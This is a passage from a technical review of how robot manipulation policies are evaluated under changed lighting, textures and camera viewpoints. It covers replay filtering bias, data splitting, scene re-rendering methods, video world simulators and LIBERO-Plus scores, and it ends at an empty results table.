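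Later papers tend to call the rejected demonstrations unsuccessful, which makes it sound as if the demonstrators failed. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), for example, trains on LIBERO data after "removing unsuccessful episodes" and idle frames. Filtering also affects the scores. *PosA-VLA* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, averaged 94.2% on three suites without the filter and 96.8% with it. A small lead over another policy could therefore come partly from the filtering.

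The replay also shifted the joint angles in the demonstrations it kept by about 0.08 radians. (At a single joint, that would move a point half a metre away by 4 cm.) *LIBERO-3D*, which added depth maps, therefore couldn't match frames to the original recordings by joint angle. It matched the action sequences instead, then used state replay on the original recordings to get the depth. The colour images still come from the OpenVLA team's replay, so an image and its depth map may show the arm in slightly different places.

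### The selection effect of keeping only successful replays

Whether a replay succeeds depends partly on how much error the demonstration tolerates. A grasp with the gripper centred over a block leaves some room for drift, but one that catches the block's edge with a fingertip leaves almost none, so its replay is more likely to fail and be filtered out. The filtered data therefore contain too many error-tolerant demonstrations, and the imbalance grows as the altered scene gets harder.

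This can produce a false result. Suppose that half of the demonstrations are forgiving and half are delicate. In the unmodified scene, 98% of the forgiving ones and 72% of the delicate ones survive replay, so delicate demonstrations make up 42% of the survivors. With clutter on the table, 90% and 30% survive, and the delicate share falls to 25%. The experimenter then tests a policy from the starting scenes of the surviving demonstrations. The policy succeeds in 95% of the forgiving scenes and 60% of the delicate ones, with or without clutter. But its overall score is 80% without clutter and 86% with it, so clutter appears to help.

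The remedy is to use only the demonstrations that survive in every condition. Tai does something similar by counting only demonstrations whose unmodified replay succeeded, so that later failures can't come from a recording that never replayed properly. With this filtering, the result applies only to demonstrations that tolerate some error, and a study should report how many it dropped from each task. The OpenVLA team's filter changed only the training data, because they tested on LIBERO's original starting scenes.

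Retries make the selection harder to see. ManiSkill's tool can repeat a replay until it succeeds or reaches a limit. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which replays recorded actions in simulation from estimated object positions, shifts those positions before each new attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

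A demonstration that works only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing within five attempts. Retrying therefore keeps more of the delicate demonstrations, but the final success rate doesn't show how unreliable they are, so the first-attempt rate is the one to report. Shifting the objects also makes the copies start from different states.

### Checking the new images and actions

The experimenter should make an unmodified re-render first, as a control. It has to go through the same steps as the altered copies, including the same replay method, removal of idle actions and image compression. The original images are a poor control for copies made by action replay, because they contain none of the drift that replay introduces.

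The next step is to compare the control copy with the original images, pixel by pixel and at the original resolution. It helps to repeat the comparison with the new frames shifted by $k$ steps:

$$D(k)=\operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,p}\;\big|\,I^{\text{new}}_{t+k}(p)-I^{\text{orig}}_{t}(p)\,\big|$$

Here $I_t(p)$ is the brightness of pixel $p$ at step $t$. Video compression and graphics hardware both alter pixels slightly, so the difference may not reach zero, but it should be small and lowest at $k=0$. If it's lowest at $k=1$, the new frames are one step late. After action replay, a difference that grows over the episode suggests drift.

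Trying mirrored and rotated versions as well would have caught the fault in *libero_goal_no_noops_lerobot*, a converted LIBERO dataset. Its source pipeline flipped each image vertically and then rotated it by 180 degrees, which reversed left and right. It did not reverse the recorded actions, so a policy trained on these images would learn to reach to the side opposite the bowl. If the test images were not reversed in the same way, the policy would reach the wrong way.

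Correct images can still be paired with the wrong actions. For a robot arm, the experimenter can check whether each recorded command agrees with the movement that follows it, and whether the two agree best without a time shift. Joint readings also need to match the images in time. Clémente and colleagues revised their pipeline to pair each frame with the readings from its own time step, as happens during testing. Their smallest policy's LIBERO score rose from 93.4% to 97.9%, but the revision also changed the simulator version, the filtering and the training schedule, so the alignment may account for only part of the gain.

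The instruction should also stay the same, unless it is the factor under test. Clémente and colleagues found that the released LIBERO-Plus test took its instructions from file names, so in a lighting test the policy received the usual sentence with "light 1" at the end. All 8,493 test scenes outside the language category had a fault of this kind. Correcting the text left one policy's overall score unchanged, raised another's by 19 points, and changed how some policies ranked.

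With action replay, the experimenter should then compare the success rates for each factor. New lighting doesn't affect the physics, so recorded actions should succeed about as often under a dim lamp as in the unmodified re-render. If the rate drops from 85% to 70% under the dim lamp, and chance can't explain the gap, the code that dims the lamp has probably changed something else. Added objects normally lower the rate, because some will block the recorded motion. Fei and colleagues give totals, more than 20,000 of 22,400, which don't show which factors lost the most.

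### Splitting by source demonstration

The experimenter should divide the demonstrations into training and test sets before rendering anything. robomimic recommends this order for its extraction script, so that every file the script makes from a recording inherits the same split.

Splitting the data into training and test sets after re-rendering is risky because all copies of a demonstration share the same actions and, under state replay, the same states. Suppose each demonstration has five renderings, and the experimenter randomly assigns 80% of all renderings to training. The chance that the training set contains at least one other rendering of the same demonstration as a given test rendering is about $1-0.2^4$, or 99.8%. A policy that had memorised the motion from a bright copy could do well on the dim one, and the experimenter would count this as generalisation to new lighting.

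Each copy should also include the name of its source demonstration and the original frame numbers. The OpenVLA team's dataset had no usable link to its source demonstrations, so *LIBERO-3D* had to match 1,693 episodes to their sources by comparing actions. Its own files record this information, so anyone who renders the data again can keep copies of the same demonstration on the same side of the split.

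## How to re-render real camera footage and check the result on robots

A recording from a real robot holds images, joint readings and actions, but no simulator state, such as the positions of the lamps or the shape of the back of a bowl. To change the lighting or the camera afterwards, the experimenter has to estimate these from the images. The estimates contain errors, and a policy may react to the errors instead of the intended change. A study of this kind therefore needs more controls than a simulated one, and at least a few trials on a real robot.

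### Relighting by inverse rendering

A dark patch in an image may be black paint or a shadow. Moving the lamp shifts the shadow but not the paint, so a relighting program has to tell the two apart. Inverse rendering does this by estimating surfaces and light separately. In the method of Jin and colleagues, it works on the first frame of a demonstration:

1. A pretrained network estimates the base colour, roughness, metallic quality, orientation and depth of the surface at each pixel.
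2. An optimiser adjusts these estimates until a frame rendered from them matches the recorded one.
3. A renderer draws the frame again under a new environment map, an image that stores how much light arrives from each direction.
4. A video model fine-tuned on robot footage carries the new lighting through the remaining frames.

The third step computes the new colour of a pixel as

$$I^{*}=\int_{\Omega} M(\omega)\,\lambda(\omega)\,(\omega\cdot N)\,d\omega$$

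Here $\Omega$ is the half-sphere of directions above the surface, $\lambda(\omega)$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega$, $M(\omega)$ describes how much of it the surface reflects towards the camera, and $N$ is the direction the surface faces. The factor $\omega\cdot N$ weakens light that strikes at a shallow angle. Relighting changes only $\lambda$, so the objects keep their materials. The video model relights the whole sequence from the first frame in 20 seconds, whereas inverse rendering takes about ten minutes per frame, or ten hours for a 61-frame demonstration.

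Jin and colleagues trained policies for two tasks, placing a pear on a plate and fitting a square nut over a peg. Each policy learned from 200 real demonstrations, and some also learned from 60 relit copies. The group ran 1,000 trials on a real arm, nearly all under six new lighting conditions. They report that the relit copies raised the average score from about 14% to about 53%, a gain in percentage points that they give as "38.75%". But half of that score is for reaching the object, and the success rate for reaching rose from 19% to 85%. The rate of completed pick-and-place rose only from 8.75% to 20%.

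None of the real demonstrations were recorded under the six test lighting conditions, but the group estimated an environment map for each condition and relit copies of the demonstrations to match. The experiment therefore shows that relighting can partly replace recording under a known lamp, but not that the policy works under lamps nobody anticipated.

The group also recorded the same motions under a real blue lamp and compared those images with the relit ones. The relit images had weaker shadows, mainly because the environment map was only 32 by 16 pixels. Such images would therefore be an easier test for a policy than the real lamp would.

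### Reconstructing the scene to move the camera

Relighting leaves every object where it was in the picture. A moved camera sees surfaces that were hidden before, so the program needs a 3D model of the scene. Two kinds are common. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small network trained on photographs of one scene, which gives the colour and density at any point in it. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. To colour a pixel, the renderer goes through the blobs from front to back:

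$$C=\sum_{i} c_i\,o_i\prod_{j<i}(1-o_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $o_i$ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. Blobs are easier to edit than the weights of a network, because an experimenter can select the ones that make up the bowl and move or recolour them.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation*, reconstruct a motionless scene from photographs. They align the reconstruction with the robot's coordinates by adjusting it until the arm's outline matches the one computed from the robot's design file. Then they assign blobs to each segment of the arm. Given a set of joint angles, the program calculates where each segment should be and moves its blobs there. This resembles state replay, with the joint readings as the state. For new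 lighting, they scale and shift the colours of all the blobs and add some noise. This is cruder than inverse rendering because the recorded shadows get lighter or darker but don't move.

Joint readings don't show where a pushed or dropped object went. *ExoGS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the objects with several depth cameras while a person performs the task wearing an exoskeleton, a jointed copy of the robot's arm. *InfiNoVA* (Gottam, Rueckert and Dave, 2026) avoids tracking by filming each demonstration with five synchronised cameras and reconstructing the whole scene from scratch at every time step. The reconstruction takes about seven minutes per episode.

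In InfiNoVA's robot tests, a SmolVLA policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in 65.3% of trials from that viewpoint and 7.5% from random ones, averaged over four tasks. Adding rendered views to the training data raised success from random viewpoints to 40.5%. On the pick-and-place task, training on real images from all five cameras gave 24% success, compared with 40% for the rendered views. However, every policy made the same number of passes through its data, so the policy with thousands of rendered episodes also received far more training updates, which may explain part of its advantage.

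### Generating frames with an image or video model

A generative model can work from a single image. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give an image editor a frame from a robot's camera and an instruction, such as to add a black trash can at the edge of the mat. The editor has learned from other images what scenes tend to look like, so it can fill in regions the camera never saw, though the result may look plausible and still be wrong.

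Gottam and colleagues found errors when they tested VISTA, a method that generates new camera views from one image. After they fine-tuned it on their robot footage, it put two sponges from the stacking task into a pick-and-place scene. In another episode, it deleted the cube the robot was supposed to pick up. Later in that episode, a second cube appeared where the bowl should have been, although the gripper was already holding the first. Each image kept its original action, so the policy would learn to reach for a cube that wasn't there.

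The usual measures of image quality barely reflected the problem, because a missing cube covers few pixels. One of them, PSNR, which is based on the average squared pixel error, was 15.1 decibels for VISTA and 16.7 for InfiNoVA. These values correspond to typical errors of roughly 17% and 15% of the brightness range. Yet the policy trained on VISTA's views succeeded in only 7.5% of trials from random viewpoints, no better than the policy with no added views. VISTA did help in tests by Yang and colleagues, which used other tasks and another policy. Average success under new and moving viewpoints rose from 6.1% to 40.6% with VISTA, and to 80.6% with their own splats.

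A generative model makes fewer such mistakes if a simulator supplies the position of every object. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) runs a task in simulation and uses a video model to redraw the plain simulator images in a realistic style. The re-rendered footage is simulated, but the video model was trained on real recordings. An AI agent rebuilt real robot episodes in a simulator and replayed their actions, which produced 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos. The agent kept a pair only if the real and simulated outlines of every visible object overlapped by at least 80% in the sampled frames.

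The group then trained policies on two datasets that had the same 50 trajectories per task, with the same actions, and differed only in their images. On a real robot, pi0.5 succeeded in 27.8% of 90 trials after training on the plain simulator images and in 60.0% after training on the redrawn ones. Training on 50 human demonstrations per task gave 62.2%. Because the trajectories match, the difference between the first two figures comes from appearance, apart from chance variation between trials.

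Redrawing can also shift when the gripper and object interact. In about 95% of the events that the group checked, the interaction occurred within half a second of its time in the simulator, which is about 12 actions at the robot's rate of 25 actions a second. The results suggest that shifts of this size are acceptable for training, but they are too large for an open-loop test that compares actions frame by frame.

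### When a moved camera needs a new action

Moving a tripod camera preserves the label, because the bowl and gripper stay where they were and the recorded motion is still correct. If the policy outputs motions relative to the camera, the experimenter has to convert the recorded motions to the new camera direction. A wrist camera, however, moves with the gripper. A view from 2 cm further left normally means that the gripper is also 2 cm further left, and repeating the recorded motion from there would miss the bowl.

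Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *NeRF in the Palm of Your Hand*, calculate the corrected action as follows. Let $T_k$ be the gripper's pose, meaning its position and orientation, at step $k$, and let $\hat T_k$ be the pose that the demonstrator commanded. The recorded action is the motion from one to the other, as measured from the gripper:

$$a_k=T_k^{-1}\,\hat T_k$$

The method displaces the gripper by a small random motion $\varepsilon$, so that its new pose is $\tilde T_k=T_k\,\varepsilon$. The target stays the same, so the correct action becomes

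$$\tilde a_k=\tilde T_k^{-1}\,\hat T_k=\varepsilon^{-1}a_k$$

The new action combines two motions, first undoing the displacement and then making the recorded motion. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 cm to the left and the recorded action was 1 cm forward, the new action is 2 cm right and 1 cm forward. The command to open or close the gripper doesn't change.

A NeRF trained on that one demonstration renders the image from the displaced camera. An open gripper always covers the same pixels of a wrist image, so the method leaves those pixels out of the reconstruction and pastes the gripper back afterwards. Because a NeRF models the scene as static, the method uses only the frames before the gripper closes.

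The group tested whether the new image matters by displacing the pose and correcting the action while keeping the old image. Adding these mismatched pairs of image and action gave 1.7% success on a simulated grasping benchmark, much worse than the 25.6% with no added data. The full method reached 75.6%. On a real arm with eight objects, it raised the number of successful grasps from 62 to 98 in 160 trials.

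The pasted-in gripper also shows whether the camera or the gripper is out of place. If someone knocks the wrist camera 2 cm out of place while the gripper stays on its path, the view of the table is the same as if the gripper and camera had moved together, but the recorded action is still correct. Only the position of the fingers in the image distinguishes the two cases. A study of badly mounted cameras should therefore shift the fingers in the image and keep the recorded action, while a study of a misplaced gripper should keep the fingers where they are in the image and change the action.

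Correcting one step at a time can't produce a detour around an obstacle. In *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) plan a whole new path from a new starting pose to the pose just before the demonstrator touched the object, and render every view along it. They also add obstacles to the reconstruction and plan around them. On a real cup-serving task with unfamiliar obstacles, the policy trained on such detours succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with one success for the policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

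Both groups wanted more training data, but their corrected labels can also serve as the new correct actions when testing a relevant change open-loop, without a simulator.

### Separating artefacts from the intended change

Suppose that a policy's action error rises when the experimenter moves the camera in a reconstructed scene. The new viewpoint may be responsible, or the policy may be reacting to blur, flicker or a deformed object. Write $E_{\text{rec}}$ for the error on the recorded frames, $E(\hat r_0)$ for the error on a reconstruction from the original viewpoint, and $E(\hat r_1)$ for the error from the new one. Then

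$$E(\hat r_1)-E_{\text{rec}}=\big[E(\hat r_0)-E_{\text{rec}}\big]+\big[E(\hat r_1)-E(\hat r_0)\big]$$

The first bracketed term is the effect of reconstruction alone, which an unmodified re-render measures, as in the pseudo-simulation study of driving. The second term still mixes the effect of the viewpoint with artefacts that appear only away from the recorded viewpoints, where blur and stray specks tend to get worse.

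The most direct remedy is to compare the rendering with a real photograph of the changed condition. An experimenter can record a few demonstrations with a second camera, leave that camera's images out of the reconstruction, and then render the scene from its position. If the frozen policy predicts different actions from the photograph and the rendering of the same moment, the rendering is at fault. The same check works for lighting changed with a lamp, if the robot repeats the motion exactly.

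A simulator allows a larger version of this check because it can render the true image from any viewpoint. Pan and colleagues put simulated demonstrations through their reconstruction process, then trained one set of policies on the reconstructed images and another on the true images, with the same paths and actions. The policies trained on reconstructions did worse by 8% with few demonstrations and by 11% with many. Widening the camera rotations also stopped helping at about 50 degrees, apparently because poorer images offset the gain in variety.

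Comparisons without matched recordings are hard to interpret. In ExoGS, policies trained on unaltered renderings succeeded in 48% of trials at putting an object in a box and closing it, against 64% for policies trained on ordinary camera images. ExoGS attributes the difference mainly to the visual gap between renderings and real images. But the rendered demonstrations were recorded with the exoskeleton and the camera-image demonstrations by remote control of the robot, so the motions differed too. On unscrewing a bottle cap, which was very difficult by remote control, policies trained on renderings succeeded in 24% of trials, against 8% for those trained on camera images. Reconstructing and rendering the remote-control recordings would have removed this confound.

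Generative models also need a check for randomness. Gottam and colleagues generated the same view five times from the same inputs and measured how much the copies differed on a perceptual scale. The average difference was 0.28 for VISTA and 0.14 for InfiNoVA. An experimenter can feed such copies to the policy and measure how much its prediction varies. If the variation is as large as the measured shift $\Delta$ between normal and dim light, that shift isn't evidence of sensitivity to light.

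Frames that look fine individually may flicker when played in sequence. Jin and colleagues compared their method with IC-Light, an image relighting model that they applied to each frame separately. On a perceptual measure, consecutive frames from IC-Light differed about three and a half times as much as those from their method. Training on IC-Light's output gave an average score of about 11%, slightly below the 14% from training without relit copies. IC-Light's lighting was also less accurate, so the flicker may not have caused the low score.

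Automatic filters can remove the worst images, but they create the same selection problem as action replay. Majumdar and colleagues generate four versions of each edit and have a vision-language model choose the best. If none follows the instruction, they drop the frame. The dropped frames may well be the crowded ones, where both the editor and the policy have the most trouble. The remedy is the same as for action replay.

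### Predicting robot performance from altered images

A test on images may not predict what the robot will do, even if the images are perfect. To check whether it does, Majumdar and colleagues edited real camera frames to show twelve changed conditions and predicted the success rate of two policies in each. They then set up the conditions physically and ran more than 500 trials.

Their prediction doesn't use action error. It uses the policy's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers $\phi(o)$ that a middle layer of the network produces. For each edited frame, the method measures the distance from $\phi(o)$ to the nearest representations of normal training frames. It counts the frame as an anomaly if this distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The group chooses $\tau$ so that the share of anomalies among normal held-out frames equals the policy's known failure rate. The predicted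 success rate under change $f$ is then

$$\hat S_f = 1-\frac{\text{number of edited frames with distance above }\tau}{\text{number of edited frames}}$$

If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, $\tau$ flags 35% of normal frames. If it flags 90% of frames with a raised table, the predicted success rate with the raised table is 10%. The method needs only images from the start of each episode, not correct actions, so it can also handle changes that alter which actions are correct.

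On average, the predictions differed from the measured success rates by 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.10 is about as low as the experiment could show, because with roughly 20 trials per policy and condition, chance alone would produce an average difference of up to about 0.09. An error of 0.19 is more serious for a policy that starts at 65%, but it is still small enough to tell harmless changes from disastrous ones. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower success far more.

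The predictions also helped the group decide what to record next. They collected new demonstrations in the three conditions with the worst predictions and trained the policy further. Its success rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five in conditions where they had collected no new demonstrations.

The method assumes that an unfamiliar image leads to failure. If red light changes a policy's internal representation a lot but the policy still acts correctly, the method would underestimate its performance.

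*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated and real changes without editing any images. The team put coloured lamps, patterned paper and extra objects around a real robot that picked up items from a counter, using a policy trained on over 115,000 demonstrations.

| Change | Success on the real robot |
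|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distracting objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera direction | 45.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 trials for each variant of a change, or 24 to 36 trials per changed condition. That is too few to rank lighting against distracting objects, but enough to separate the last two rows from the rest. In simulation, on three tasks with 100 new settings per factor, table texture and camera position were again harder than the other three factors. New backgrounds were the easiest change on the robot, but in simulation they were harder than new lighting or distracting objects. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because the real training data already contained many backgrounds.

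The simulated and real policies had different architectures and training data, so this is only evidence that some changes tend to be harder than others, not that a simulated test can predict how a particular policy will do on a robot. The disagreement over backgrounds is a reason to doubt that it can, since a policy's sensitivity depends heavily on what varied in its own demonstrations.

### Testing policies in learned video simulators

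A learned video simulator, or world model, takes a starting image and a robot's actions and generates the frames that would follow. If the policy chooses each action from the generated frames, as in PiL-World, the test is closed-loop and needs no physics engine or robot. A vision-language model typically labels the generated video as a success or failure.

Several groups reported close agreement with real robots in 2026. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between closed-loop scores in their video model and real evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies on the same 90 real sessions and reported a correlation of 0.983. In the second study, however, the video model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. If the policies had chosen those actions from real camera images, as the description suggests, the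 result shows that the model can predict the outcome of given actions, but not that a policy would choose the same actions from generated frames.

A correlation across policies also doesn't show whether a video model captures the effect of a perturbation. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time in normal light, and dim light lowers each rate by 10 percentage points. A video model that did not account for the dimmer light would still predict 80%, 50% and 20%. Its predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the real results in dim light, although it had missed the whole effect. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes a second common measure, rank violation, which penalises a model for putting two policies in the wrong order. The model in this example would get a perfect score on that measure too.

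The most relevant evidence comes from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which compares several policies under new backgrounds, small and large distracting objects, and new objects to handle. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for backgrounds and distracting objects. All the policies did badly on the robot when handling new objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

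Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the video model than on the robot. A constant bias would cancel out of the gap $G_B$, because it affects normal and changed scenes equally. But the 20 starting scenes per task came from the model's training distribution. The bias could well be larger in changed scenes, which are less common in that distribution.

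Failures are particularly hard to simulate. A video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations might show a cup rising with a gripper that had missed it. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that accurately replaying recorded episodes doesn't qualify a model to evaluate policies, since it must also reproduce outcomes such as spilling. A model whose results match the robot's on today's policies may also fail to match them on the next one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a model may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model.

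The robot trials for a re-rendering study should therefore vary the conditions as well as the policies. If there is time for only a few conditions, the experimenter should include the unaltered scene, the change with the largest predicted drop in performance, and a change predicted to have no effect. Only the last can reveal a drop that was missed in tests on the altered images.

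## How to vary lighting, textures and camera position

Changing the lighting, the tabletop texture or the position of a tripod camera leaves the recorded actions correct, so an experimenter can test these changes open-loop or closed-loop. LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) counts successes for ten frozen policies, and most later work on robot arms uses its parameters.

### Which parameters to change

| Factor | Parameter | Change in LIBERO-Plus |
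|---|---|---|
| Light | Colour | Strength of the red, green and blue light that surfaces scatter evenly |
| Light | Direction | Angle of a distant lamp with parallel rays |
| Light | Highlights | Strength of the bright spots on shiny surfaces |
| Light | Shadows | On or off |
| Texture | Scene | New surroundings, such as brick instead of painted walls, from 950 textures |
| Texture | Work surface | New pattern on the tabletop or floor |
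| Camera | Distance | 1.01 to 2.00 times the original, along the line of sight |
| Camera | Position on a sphere | Azimuth and elevation, within cones of 15° to 75° |
| Camera | Orientation | Turned or tilted by 2° to 10° without moving |

Changing one parameter can easily change another by accident. If the experimenter switches a white lamp to pure red, the scene turns red but also loses two thirds of its light. A control with white light at a third of the original strength separates the effect of colour from that of brightness. Pure red light also makes a green cup look black. If a black cup stands next to it and the instruction asks for the green one, the recorded action is still correct, but no policy could work it out from the image.

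Several colours of light are worth testing, because a policy may handle some better than others. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports real-robot trials in which pi0.5 had an average progress score of 0.73 on moving ingredients in normal light, 0.53 in red light and 0.10 in green light. With only three trials per colour, this is weak evidence that the colour matters.

Turning the lamp moves the shadows, and a policy can use shadows to judge how high the gripper is above the table. Running the test with shadows on and off shows whether they matter. MuJoCo, the physics engine LIBERO uses, adds a headlight by default that points wherever the camera does, so moving the camera also changes the lighting unless the experimenter turns the headlight off.

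LIBERO-Plus combines surroundings and work surface in a single background score. Separate scores would be better, because on Xie and colleagues' real robot a new table texture reduced performance far more than a new background did.

For the camera, let $p$ be the centre of the scene, $\rho$ the camera's distance from it, $\theta$ its azimuth (the angle around the table) and $\phi$ its elevation. The camera then stands at

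$$c=p+\rho\,(\cos\phi\cos\theta,\;\cos\phi\sin\theta,\;\sin\phi)$$

Changing the camera's distance scales $\rho$, and changing its position on the sphere alters $\theta$ and $\phi$. After moving the camera around the sphere, the experimenter should point it back at $p$, or its orientation changes as well.

The upper ends of these ranges are large. At a distance of one metre, a change of 15° in one angle can move the camera 26 cm, and a change of 75° can move it 1.2 metres. With a 45° field of view, turning the camera by 10° shifts the middle of a 256-pixel image by about 54 pixels, a fifth of its width. Doubling the distance halves the bowl's width in pixels. The experimenter should check that the bowl is still visible, since a policy that fails because the arm hides the bowl may not have failed to generalise.

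### Results for frozen policies

Three of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The standard version uses a separate copy for each LIBERO suite, another was trained on all four suites together, and the third has no wrist camera. RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, and pi0-FAST is a version of pi0 that compresses its actions. NORA, WorldVLA and UniVLA are separate designs. The table gives success rates in percent on the original and altered scenes.

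| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| pi0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| pi0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
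| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

All ten policies lost more from camera changes than from lighting changes. The average loss was 62 percentage points for camera changes, 30 for lighting and 23 for background. These averages depend on the ranges that Fei and colleagues chose, because there is no common scale for comparing a 10° camera turn with a red lamp.

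The public benchmark omits tasks that all or most of the tested policies solved, which leaves 10,030. Scores on this filtered set differ slightly from those in the table above. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56.4% of the camera tasks instead of 59.7%. A new policy's score on the filtered set should therefore be compared only with other scores on that set.

### Why a moved camera does more damage

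A bowl still covers the same pixels under a new lamp, so a policy that recognises it can convert those pixels into an arm movement as it did in training. After the camera moves, the same conversion gives the wrong movement, even if the policy recognises the bowl perfectly.

Suppose that a camera looks straight down from height $Z$, and a bowl stands at a distance $X$ to the right of the point below it. In the image, the bowl appears at a distance from the centre of

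$$u=\frac{fX}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A policy trained at this height has in effect learned to reach $\hat X=uZ/f$ to the right. If the experimenter raises the camera to $kZ$, the bowl appears at $u=fX/(kZ)$, and the learned rule gives $\hat X=X/k$. With a bowl 15 cm to the right and a camera one and a half times as high, the policy reaches 10 cm and misses by 5 cm.

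Turning or zooming a camera without moving it shifts each pixel by an amount that doesn't depend on how far away the object is, so one fixed remapping of the image reverses the change, except at the edges. Moving the camera sideways by a distance $b$ shifts an object at depth $Z$ by $fb/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. No single remapping can correct this, because a raised gripper shifts more than the table below it and may now hide the bowl.

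*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests these changes separately, and its results fit this explanation. At the fourth severity level, the policy LingBot-VA's success rate on the Long tasks fell from 95.0% to 82.2% when the field of view changed, 54.8% when the camera was turned and 36.4% when it was moved. Eight other sets of results on those tasks show the same order. The sizes of the changes may also have contributed to this order, because there is no natural way to match a rotation in degrees to a movement in centimetres.

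With real footage, an experimenter can imitate a slightly turned or zoomed camera by warping the recorded images, without reconstructing the scene in 3D.

In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem by changing how a policy expresses its actions. Most policies output movements along the fixed axes of the room or robot. Theirs first predicts a rotation $R_t$ from the current observation, then a movement in the rotated frame, and converts it back:

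$$\Delta x_t=R_t\,\Delta x_t^{\text{local}}$$

The local movement needed to approach a handle can then be much the same whichever way the handle points. The policy succeeded in 69.7% of camera tasks and 98.3% of lighting tasks.

Whether performance improved most under camera changes depends on the baseline. Compared with OpenVLA-OFT's scores on the unfiltered tasks, which the group uses, the gain was 10.0 points for camera changes and 12.5 for lighting changes. Compared with its scores on the filtered tasks, the gains were 13.3 and 9.6 points. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the public benchmark is the filtered one and mixing the two sets can change the ranking.

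### What a wrist camera adds

LIBERO-Plus moves only the third-person camera. The wrist camera stays fixed relative to the gripper, so an object in the middle of the wrist camera's image is in front of the gripper wherever the third-person camera is placed.

Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. Under lighting changes it was 85.8% with the wrist camera and 68.2% without, and under background changes the two versions scored almost the same. The version without a wrist camera was trained separately, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the gap under camera changes is too large to dismiss.

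Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to find out why several policies coped well with new lighting. Success fell to nearly zero when every view was black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials when only the third-person view was black. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist view provides close-range information that new lighting barely disturbs.

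The blackout shows that the wrist view alone is enough for many tasks, but not how much the new lighting altered the wrist images. A simulator allows a more direct test, because it can render one camera's view under the new lighting and the other's under the old. If success falls only when the third-person view has the new lighting, the explanation is right.

Blacking out the third-person view also provides a baseline for the camera test. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time with a moved camera may have adapted to the new viewpoint, or it may be relying on its wrist camera. If it also succeeds 60% of the time with the third-person view blacked out, the moved view is probably contributing little. If it does better with the view blacked out, the moved view is causing errors. This baseline is imperfect because a black frame is also unlike anything in the training data.

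### Scores in late 2026

The best policies now lose very little under LIBERO-Plus's lighting and background changes, but they still lose much more when the camera changes. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the policy ABot-M0 built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B. Trained only on standard LIBERO, it succeeded in 96.8% of unchanged trials, 94.9% under new lighting, 94.1% with new backgrounds and 65.7% with a changed camera. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 93.1% success under new lighting and 41.5% with a changed camera.

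This order doesn't hold for every policy. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 77.2% of camera tasks but only 53.5% of lighting tasks and 55.6% of background tasks. *Leap-VLA* suggests that the policy relies on geometry and motion but is overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Changes to a policy can improve its performance from new camera positions without improving it under new lighting. *StellaVLA* (2026) compares two policies with the same language backbone, action network and robot data. One also received a written and illustrated description of a similar demonstration, and learned to describe its own movements during training. It scored 70.5% from new camera positions, compared with 47.0% for the plain policy, while both scored about 96% under new lighting. Because the policies differed in two ways, the comparison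 can't show which difference raised the camera score.

The next table lists recent results from policies whose only LIBERO training data were the standard demonstrations. Many were first trained on other robot data or video. The scores for pi0.5 and Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video model, come from *CogACT2* (2026).

| Policy | Camera | Light | Background | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
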